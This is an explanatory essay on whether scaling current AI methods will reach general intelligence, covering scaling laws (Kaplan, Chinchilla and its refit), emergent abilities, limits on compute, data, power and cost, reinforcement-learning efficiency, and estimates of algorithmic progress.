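# Scaling-only views of AI progress and the problem of forecasting the next method

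## What is claimed when people say that AI only needs to be scaled?

Scaling an AI system means building a bigger one of the same kind, with more adjustable numbers inside it, and training it with more data and computing power ("compute"). Much of the progress in AI since about 2020 has come with scaling. Some researchers conclude that today's methods, given enough compute and data, will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) without further basic inventions. AGI here means a system that matches humans on most cognitive tasks. Opponents of this scaling-only view hold that progress has depended on new methods all along and that AGI will require more of them.

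A good part of the disagreement comes from people on both sides using the word "scaling" loosely, so some terms need to be defined.

### How the systems work

The systems in dispute are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on parameters, numbers that set the strength of the connections between a model's units (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, 2026). Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. A network's architecture is the fixed layout of its computations. Training repeatedly nudges the parameters in whichever direction improves a score, called the training objective.

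Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Suppose a user gives such a model the words "Jefferson was President after". The program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In a step called attention, the network computes how relevant every earlier token is to each token and mixes in information from those earlier tokens in proportion. The list for "after" therefore takes in information from "Jefferson" and "President". After many layers, the network uses the list at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, with "Adams" and "Washington" presumably ranked high. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next.

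A diffusion model works on the whole output at once and improves it in steps. Given a request for a red ball on grass, the program starts from a frame of random coloured dots. In each round, a network estimates which part of the frame is noise, and the program removes a little of it. After some tens of rounds, a reddish smear over green has become a ball with a shadow. Developers train the network by adding known amounts of noise to real pictures and having it separate the noise from the picture. "Transformer" names an architecture and "diffusion" names a way of training and generating, so the two can be combined, and many diffusion models contain a transformer.

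Language models learn in stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a mathematics problem, for example, a checker marks the answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely next time. The reward can also come from people who rate the answers. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cites a finding that human raters liked a small model trained on such ratings as much as a model more than 100 times larger without that training.

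Test-time compute is the computation that a model uses while answering. A model that must reply with the first thing it produces does badly at hard problems, as a person would. If it can write out a long chain of intermediate steps, it can try things and correct them. Aschenbrenner estimates that, at a human pace of about 100 tokens a minute, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of thought and several million to months. He also cites a 2021 result by Jones on the board game Hex, in which using roughly 16 times more compute during play was as effective as using 10 times more in training. Reasoning models combine test-time compute with reinforcement learning, which trains them to work at length before they answer.

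### Three versions of the claim

The strict version keeps the architecture and objective fixed and adds only parameters, data and training time. For language, this means that a transformer trained to predict the next token will become an AGI if it is big enough and trained on enough text. Popular definitions tend to describe this version, but often with a weaker conclusion. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a journalist's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the hypothesis as the idea that "simply increasing the amount of data, training time, and parameters" will improve performance. One can accept that bigger models perform better and still doubt that scaling alone will produce an AGI.

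Under the broad version, developers may also add and tune known training methods, such as reinforcement learning after pre-training, and use longer chains of reasoning, tools such as a web browser, and cleaner data. This version excludes only new basic ideas. How much it excludes depends on which ideas count as basic, and its defenders seldom specify this.

The general version of the claim comes from Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). It holds that general methods that can use ever more compute will, in the long run, beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. The essay does not favour transformers or any other architecture, and it does not predict when AGI will arrive.

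Anyone who accepts the strict version must also accept the broad one, because the broad version's additions are optional. The general version is separate, and could be true even if transformers are replaced, as earlier methods were.

| Version | What may change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Parameters, data and training time | Larger models of the same design stop gaining ability, or usable data run out, short of AGI |
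| Broad | All of that, plus known methods such as reinforcement learning and test-time compute | Some human ability stays out of reach while every known ingredient grows, then yields to a new architecture or a new way of learning |
| General | Any method that can absorb more compute | Systems built around human knowledge of a field keep their lead as compute grows |

The strict version is the easiest to test and the furthest from current practice. Leading models now go through reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so their successes cannot confirm it. Nobody has tested whether pre-training alone would have got as far with much more text than exists. The general version is very hard to refute, because Sutton grants that built-in human knowledge "always helps in the short term". A method that uses such knowledge counts against his view only if its advantage lasts, and he does not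 say how long it must last.

### Where the idea comes from

Early neural network researchers already held a form of this belief, and decades ago the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computation to guess when machines would match various animals. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, supported the belief with examples from the history of AI. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical programs (hidden Markov models) beat programs full of hand-coded knowledge about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed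 features with networks that keep little more than convolution, the use of one small filter all over an image. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

The history in Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" counts against the view that the present architecture is the last. Hidden Markov models, which relied on heavy computation, won out in speech recognition, and then deep networks displaced them. Sutton wanted researchers to build in only "the meta-methods" that can discover things, and to leave out what people have already discovered. He has since sided with the critics of language models. R&D World, a trade publication, calls that a reversal, but the essay never endorsed language models.

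Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that he wrote down the same hypothesis two years before Sutton, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Clever new techniques matter little, on this account, and about seven things matter a lot:

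- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can go on scaling
- two further items that keep the arithmetic numerically stable

Amodei considers this hypothesis "basically the same" as *The Bitter Lesson*. In practice he defends the broad version, with today's language models as the systems to be scaled. Its item about objectives covers both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, so when companies added reinforcement learning to their language models, he could count it as more of the same. A third objective would presumably fit as well. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and it makes his report that he has seen little out of line with it less impressive than it sounds. He still holds the hypothesis, and his company's fortunes depend on whether it is right. He puts 90% on what he calls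 a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main technical doubt concerns work that nobody can easily check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) is the fullest statement of the strict version. Branwen, an independent writer, was responding to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that May. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and an architecture that Branwen thought obsolete. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Branwen generalised from this to the "strong scaling hypothesis", which is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

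Branwen argues that predicting text can lead so far because a model would have to keep track of people, causes and motives to get rid of its last errors. He measures error in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the next character. Blind guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Knowing which letters are common reduces it to about 5, and knowing how to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2, the sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7. Much of the remaining gap consists of rare mistakes that barely affect the average. Guessing at random between "he" and "she" for someone called Janelle adds less than 0.02 bits per character, and forgetting who has died in a story adds far less. Branwen asks how anyone could say that a model did not understand if it predicted every text as well as a person does.

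He admitted that the argument had always felt to him like a magic trick. It shows what a model would need to predict perfectly, but not that a real model will get there. Getting there might take more text than exists, or the architecture might level off early. He was moved by the fact that GPT-3's error had kept falling about as expected from earlier, smaller models. He contrasted his view with a "weak scaling hypothesis", which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind. On that view, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece will scale once they have it.

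Branwen's forecast was broader than his definition of the scaling hypothesis. He imagined a transformer 100 times larger that handled video and pictures as well as text, inside an agent that learned by reinforcement and planned ahead across thousands of tasks. A note on the page from October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes." So the prediction that came out well was based on the broad version of the hypothesis. Branwen had already judged in 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that the hypothesis "holds up".

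The best-known slogan came in May 2022 from Nando de Freitas, then a lead researcher at DeepMind. He was a senior contributor to Gato, a single network that extended the approach of large language models beyond text and handled hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*). When a columnist denied that Gato was a step towards AGI, de Freitas replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The rest of his thread, which The Next Web printed in full in *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, called for research into more efficient models, smarter memory, more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". His example was S4, a design for handling long sequences without the transformer's attention. The slogan is strict, but the programme in the thread is at least broad, and including S4 arguably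 makes it general.

Aschenbrenner openly gave up the strict version. He divides progress into three parts: physical compute, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", his term for reinforcement learning from human ratings, chains of reasoning, tools and similar additions that release abilities a model already has. He estimates that compute and efficiency each contribute about a threefold gain per year. But he warns that the companies are running out of internet text, and that "without something new here" pre-training would hit a plateau. He bets that they will find something new, perhaps in synthetic data or self-play. This turns the broad version into a different kind of forecast, that inventions will keep arriving on schedule. Aschenbrenner more or less acknowledges this when he says that individual discoveries look random to him but the long-run trend looks like a straight line.

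He now has a financial stake in the outcome through an AI hedge fund, whose size Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion. In a later letter to his investors, he still predicts AGI around 2027 or 2028, a forecast that relies on AI systems improving themselves, according to the second-hand account in Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*.

### Arguments at cross purposes

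The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered de Freitas within days and labelled his position "Scaling-Uber-Alles". In the same passage, quoted by The Next Web, Marcus conceded that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. They agreed on that point, but de Freitas thought that large networks would learn to create and handle symbols without help, while Marcus thought that researchers must first learn from humans how to represent language and complex concepts. Measurements of how models improve with size are not direct evidence for either view.

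Four years later the exchange had barely changed. R&D World quoted both Marcus, who complained of hearing for a quarter of a century that "a little bit more data" would solve everything, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who credited his company's next model to "two years' worth of research". Marcus was attacking the strict version, which Brockman was not defending. Transformer reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Most defenders of the broad version could agree with that because of the word "just", though LeCun goes further and wants a different architecture.

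The confusion also affects how people score old predictions. In 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* introduced a set of problems from high-school competitions and argued that larger models alone would be an impractical route to strong results, so the field would probably need new algorithms. The best models then solved about 5% of the problems. Within roughly a year they solved half, and by 2024 over 90%. Aschenbrenner presents this as a case of sceptics wrongly betting against deep learning. The prediction was wrong about the pace if it implied a long wait. Yet he also reports that better training after the pre-training stage took GPT-4 from about 50% to 72% on the same test, and that chains of reasoning can help more on mathematics than a tenfold increase in compute. Those are new algorithms, or at least new methods, which the paper had said would probably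 be needed.

Patel ran into the same difficulty when he wrote both sides himself. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), a character called Skeptic argues that the data needed are 100,000 times the data available, and that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning adds any underlying ability. A character called Believer points to years of steady improvement with size, but relies on self-play, synthetic data and better training methods whenever the data problem comes up. Skeptic's point about reinforcement learning has held up poorly, since companies have now published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise steadily with more of it. At the end, Patel gave no odds for scaling alone. He put 70% on AGI by 2040 through "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances", and the other 30% on the possibility that language models "and anything even roughly in that vein" would fail.

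## What do scaling laws predict, and where do their predictions stop?

The empirical case for scaling rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the errors of many smaller training runs and then extend to larger runs that nobody has done yet. Companies trust these formulas enough to plan expensive training runs with them. But the formulas describe a model's error at predicting its data, while the dispute over AGI is about what the model can do.

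### The first laws

A language model's error (the "loss") is the average, over a long text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it always gives it one tenth. Branwen's bits per character express the same thing in other units.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most of the group worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei was among them. When they plotted loss against size on axes where every step is a factor of ten, the points fell on a straight line, the mark of a power law. With plenty of data, the loss was

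L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. For training compute the exponent is 0.050, provided that the developer splits the compute well between a bigger model and longer training, so ten times the compute takes about 11% off the loss.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. This lends support to the strict version of the scaling view, since performance seems to depend on size and very little on design. But the result only covers changes in proportions within one architecture, and switching to a different architecture is a much larger change.

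A pure power law predicts that loss will approach zero, which cannot be right because text cannot be predicted perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and found a contradiction in their own equations. At large enough scales, the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, given how little text their recipe used. The two predictions cross at around a trillion parameters and 9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of ten. They expected the laws to fail by that point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. The next year, DeepMind used about 6 × 10²³ operations to train its language model Gopher. Soon afterwards, another group showed that the recipe itself was flawed.

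### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's recipe called for a model 5.5 times bigger and 1.8 times as much training text. Hoffmann's group found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each.

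Hoffmann's group attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan's group partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for all runs, so a reading taken partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still high, which made short training look worse than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to another difference: Kaplan's group left out the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann's group counted all parameters. The omitted parameters are a large share of the total in small models.

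The formula that came out of this work is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It stands for the real unpredictability of language.
- A/N^a is the penalty for having a model of limited size.
- B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.
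- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to their runs.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The two penalties make up the reducible loss, the only part that scaling can remove.

The group tested their recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.16. Adding E gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

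How fast does the reducible loss fall as compute grows? Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND, and with C fixed, a bigger model means less text. The best split is the one where moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. If a developer keeps that balance as the budget grows, both penalties shrink in proportion to

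C^(−ab/(a + b))

With the published constants, the exponent ab/(a + b) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the reducible loss to 10^−0.154, or about 70%, of its previous value. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, and halving it twice takes about 8,000 times.

These returns diminish steeply, but the recipe held up in a demanding test. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, trained with the same compute, was a quarter of the size and used over four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every measure. The largest budget in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three fits was 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the prediction held at a budget almost 200 times larger. They acknowledged that they had only these two runs at that scale and none at scales in between.

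### What a refit does to the forecast

Two years later, four researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the fit (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*). They did not have the data, so they recovered 240 runs from the position and colour of the dots on a published chart. They fitted the same formula and got different constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

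The original error margins had already looked too narrow. Justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind group had done fewer than 500. One of its lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged errors instead of adding them up, so it stopped before finding the best constants. Rounding one constant from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print made the match with the data even worse.

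| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss of Chinchilla, from the formula | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible part of that loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Share removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve it | about 90 times | about 50 times |
| Loss with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The rows below the floor in this table are calculated from the two sets of constants. Under the refit, each halving of the loss above the floor takes much less compute, but there is much less of that loss to halve. The two formulas give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but the old constants give a loss of 1.81 for a model with 100 times its compute (last row), and under the new constants no amount of compute could get a model that low. The new floor has a standard error of 0.03, however, so a loss of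 1.81 could still be possible.

Scaling laws predict how best to divide compute between model size and training data more reliably than they predict the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the exponents a and b are close to each other, so the best number of tokens per parameter barely changes with the budget. The refit puts this number at about 20, which matches the ratio Chinchilla used and the ratio implied by Hoffmann's two other fits. But the three original fits diverge when extrapolated far enough. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, they gave optimal token counts of 216, 292 and 1,425 trillion.

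*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula by fitting it to training runs that used little compute and predicting the losses of runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened towards fiftyfold. A scaling law is best treated as "a local empirical model", in the words of the textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), so it is good for planning the next training run but a weak basis for forecasting several generations ahead.

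### The same pattern in diffusion models

Diffusion models learn a different task from language models, on different data, so they are a good test of whether smooth scaling is specific to text. Their loss measures how poorly the network separates the image from noise.

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) gave early evidence that the quality of generated images follows compute much more closely than it follows the number of parameters. The paper compared transformers of several sizes using FID, a score for how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. One network had 33 million parameters and cut the image into fine patches, while another had 130 million and used coarser patches. Each needed about 6 billion operations to process an image once, and both scored 68.4.

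*Abra*, the largest controlled study so far, comes from the company Luma AI. Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, on budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. After they excluded the smallest model as an outlier, loss fell as a power law towards a floor, as it does for text. The best ratio was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the figure for language. Their system turned a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, so a model with 2 billion parameters would need about 390 million such pictures, counting repeats.

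Training a smaller model on twice the ideal ratio of data to model size raised the loss by less than 0.5%, while training on too little data seriously hurt performance. Standard scores for image quality also improved predictably, but the best way to split extra compute between data and model size depended on the score. Most of it should go into data to improve FID, but into a bigger model to improve CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture fits its caption. Chickering and colleagues concluded that no single measure can define the best use of compute.

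Even a perfect diffusion model has some loss, because noise hides part of the picture and no network can recover it with certainty. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) estimated this floor separately and subtracted it before fitting a scaling law. The exponent in one of its fits was only 0.014, so ten times the compute would remove about 3% of the loss above the floor. This exponent can't be compared directly with those for language models, because the two losses measure different things.

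Some researchers also use diffusion to generate text, but their findings on how to scale these models conflict. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that model and data should grow at the same rate, with 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's recipe prescribes. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the model should grow faster than that recipe suggests. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of text model without extrapolating the diffusion curve, because slight noise in its exponent would have changed the answer greatly.

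Smooth power laws appear in different methods. A power law for transformers that predict text shows that they improve with more compute, but it doesn't show that they are the method that leads to AGI, because another method may follow an equally smooth one.

### From lower loss to particular abilities

The Chinchilla formula has no terms for arithmetic, programming or planning. Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem with scaling laws and compared it to the economy, where smooth overall growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

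The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher illustrates how loosely loss is connected to performance on particular tasks. Chinchilla had the lower loss, and it averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic, where a forecast based on loss would have got the direction of the change wrong.

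The connection between training loss and correct answers on a task has two links. The first is between loss on the training text and loss on the task's text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that this link generally follows its own power law across architectures and training settings, even for tasks on which the models never become accurate. Most of the dispute has been about the second link, between loss on the task and correct answers.

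*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' performance. In one of the paper's examples, three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then the score rose sharply. If abilities really do appear this way, a smooth loss curve does not predict them.

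Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per token it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement per token therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic curves became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two strict scoring rules.

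Later work has not settled the matter. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. On some tests, models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, then improved, and this remained true with smoother scoring. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published results and found that only 39% of tasks improved in the regular way that forecasting requires.

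Schaeffer's group was right that many jumps in ability disappear under measures that give partial credit, and a forecaster who picks such a measure early can see progress in small models. This is less reassuring for people who depend on the answers, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. Even when a skill improves smoothly, it can become useful or dangerous suddenly, and forecasters can't tell from the loss when that will happen.

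*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats compute growth as fairly easy to forecast, but how much that growth will improve capability as hard to forecast. It notes that simple scaling laws have predicted benchmark results well over limited ranges but have also failed. Forecasters can instead extend trends in capability directly, without first predicting loss, but that method has its own problems.

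### How far can scale be pushed?

Training compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. Hardware provides about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, and spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At a fourfold pace, a developer would need a little over three years to reach the 90-fold increase in compute that halves the reducible loss. With the refitted constants, halving the loss would take slightly less than three years.

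The best-known forecast of how long scaling can continue is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It also estimates that electricity and chips will limit training runs more tightly than data or the delays inside very large computer clusters.

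Early data fit the projection. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 25 times as many as GPT-4 a little over two years earlier. This is almost exactly fourfold growth a year, and the same pace would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations late in 2029. But much of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, which the Chinchilla formula does not cover.

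If the whole 10,000-fold increase went into pre-training, it would remove about 76% of GPT-4's remaining reducible loss under the published exponents, or about 81% under the refitted ones. That would be a fairly clear test of the strict version of the scaling view. Most of the improvement that its formula allows would be used up, so if AGI had not arrived by then, it would have to come from removing the last fifth or so of that loss.

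The supply of text is the most difficult limit for that version. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would train a model with about 40 trillion parameters on about 800 trillion tokens. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were around 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people (range: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), and expected developers to have used it all between 2026 and 2032.

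Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes an extension of the Chinchilla formula that handles this by replacing D with a smaller "effective" amount of data. The experiments behind the extension suggested that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text, and that the benefit then fades. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would be enough in theory, but they would use up the reserve, and a further tenfold increase in compute would need about three times as much text again. Pictures, video and text written by models could add more data. Genewein and colleagues think that systems may get round the shortage by learning from data they generate themselves while acting in simulations or in the real world. That may well work, but the Chinchilla constants come from human text and don't show how much such data would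 help.

The 2024 forecast put the largest training run's electricity demand at about 6 gigawatts, the output of several big nuclear reactors. It put the power available by 2030 at 1 to 5 gigawatts for a single site and 2 to 45 for a network of sites. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for the power industry, estimated that the largest runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Most of this range is above both the earlier 6-gigawatt estimate and the 5-gigawatt upper limit for a single site. If a run needed more power than one site had, developers would have to split the training between sites.

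Money may be the firmest limit. Better hardware provides part of each increase in compute, and the developer has to pay for the rest. If the growth rates above hold, halving the reducible loss means spending about 20 times as much, or about 13 times with the refitted constants. For a run that costs $500 million, the published constants imply a cost of about $10 billion after one halving, about $200 billion after two and about $4 trillion after three, which no company could pay. With the refitted constants, the cost after three halvings is about $1.1 trillion. Better algorithms would lower these costs, but someone who holds the strict version of the view cannot count on them.

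Genewein and colleagues think the pace could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but they also consider it possible that progress under current methods will reach its natural limits by then. The arithmetic here is compatible with both outcomes, since the industry can probably afford one or two more halvings, but a third seems hard to fund.

### Does reinforcement learning buy less?

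Under the broad version of the scaling view, a shortage of text matters less because companies can put their compute into reinforcement learning instead. In two 2025 essays, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* and *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute.

His first argument is that reinforcement learning provides much less information per unit of computation than pre-training. In pre-training, the model receives the correct answer for every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive only a signal of whether its final answer was correct, which carries at most one bit of information.

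His second argument uses a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Scores on a mathematics contest rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, which is the compute used while answering. But a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores only about half as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute. A gain that took 100 times more test-time compute would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord combined this with older estimates of how much pre-training compute can be replaced by test-time compute. He concluded that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take about 100 times more pre-training compute, would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

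Ord argues that reasoning models improved so fast because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the training budget. A company could multiply that part by ten, and then by ten again, without much effect on the total bill. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, a point he thought Grok 4 had roughly reached, each further tenfold increase starts from a very large sum. He calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning again by the same factor as companies already had would take about five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

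One reply comes from Amodei, who told Patel in 2026 that scores keep rising in a straight line each time reinforcement learning is scaled up by the same factor, much as they did for pre-training. The published charts do show this, but Ord's argument also assumes a straight line, and his complaint is about how steep it is.

A better reply is that the slope comes from very little evidence. OpenAI's chart covered one model and one contest, with no numbers on the compute axes, and contest scores cannot rise above 100%. That is weak support for a general rule about how much of one kind of training equals a given amount of another. The factor of a million is the product of several such estimates, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

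Others point out that better methods can make reinforcement learning more efficient. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared training recipes using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Performance followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off. Some changes of recipe raised the final level, while others only got the model to the same level sooner. This answers Ord's pessimism about progress, but only by appealing to better methods, so it doesn't support the view that more compute alone will be enough with the present recipe.

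Ord also accepts that reinforcement learning teaches models to use long chains of reasoning well, and he attributes much of the gain to that. He worries that the user then pays for the extra compute with every question, whereas the cost of pre-training is spread over all users. Falling prices partly ease this worry. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, or by a factor of 13 in another study.

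They also list what the most expensive systems had done by 2026, including producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with machine-checked proofs. Such results count against the early stall that some readers may have taken Ord to predict. They do not refute his estimate of the returns, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the results required or how much of the gain came from new training methods.

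## How much past progress came from scale and how much from new methods?

To compare how much scale and methods have contributed to AI progress, researchers need to measure both in the same unit, usually training compute. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If an old method takes 100 units of compute to reach some score and a new one takes 25, the gain is 4. Researchers call physical compute multiplied by such gains "effective compute", so 25 units used with the new method count as 100.

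A new method's gain may differ from one scale to another. Suppose that reaching a better score takes 10,000 units of compute with the old method and 500 with the new one. The gain is now 20, although neither method has changed. A method whose gain grows with compute is a scale-dependent innovation. If there have been many of these, it is hard to separate the progress that came from methods from the progress that came from scale.

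### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that better methods alone had doubled effective compute for image classification about every nine months. The margin of error ran from under four months to over two years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the same approach for text. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's loss on one of three standard collections of text. Then they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each passing year has the same effect as making the model and its training text larger:

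N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and training tokens, Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. If newer models have a lower loss than their size and data can explain, the difference counts as improvement in methods. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 20 months and effective data every 15 months, effective compute would double every 8.6 months.

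The estimate was that better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending a pace of about eight months from 2014 to 2023 gives the famous 22,000-fold gain, which later papers often attach to 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset. Physical compute grew about a millionfold after 2014, so effective compute, the product of the two gains, grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten counts the same, physical compute supplied nearly 60% of that growth. A separate calculation averaged what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. It attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute and data and 5–40% to better methods.

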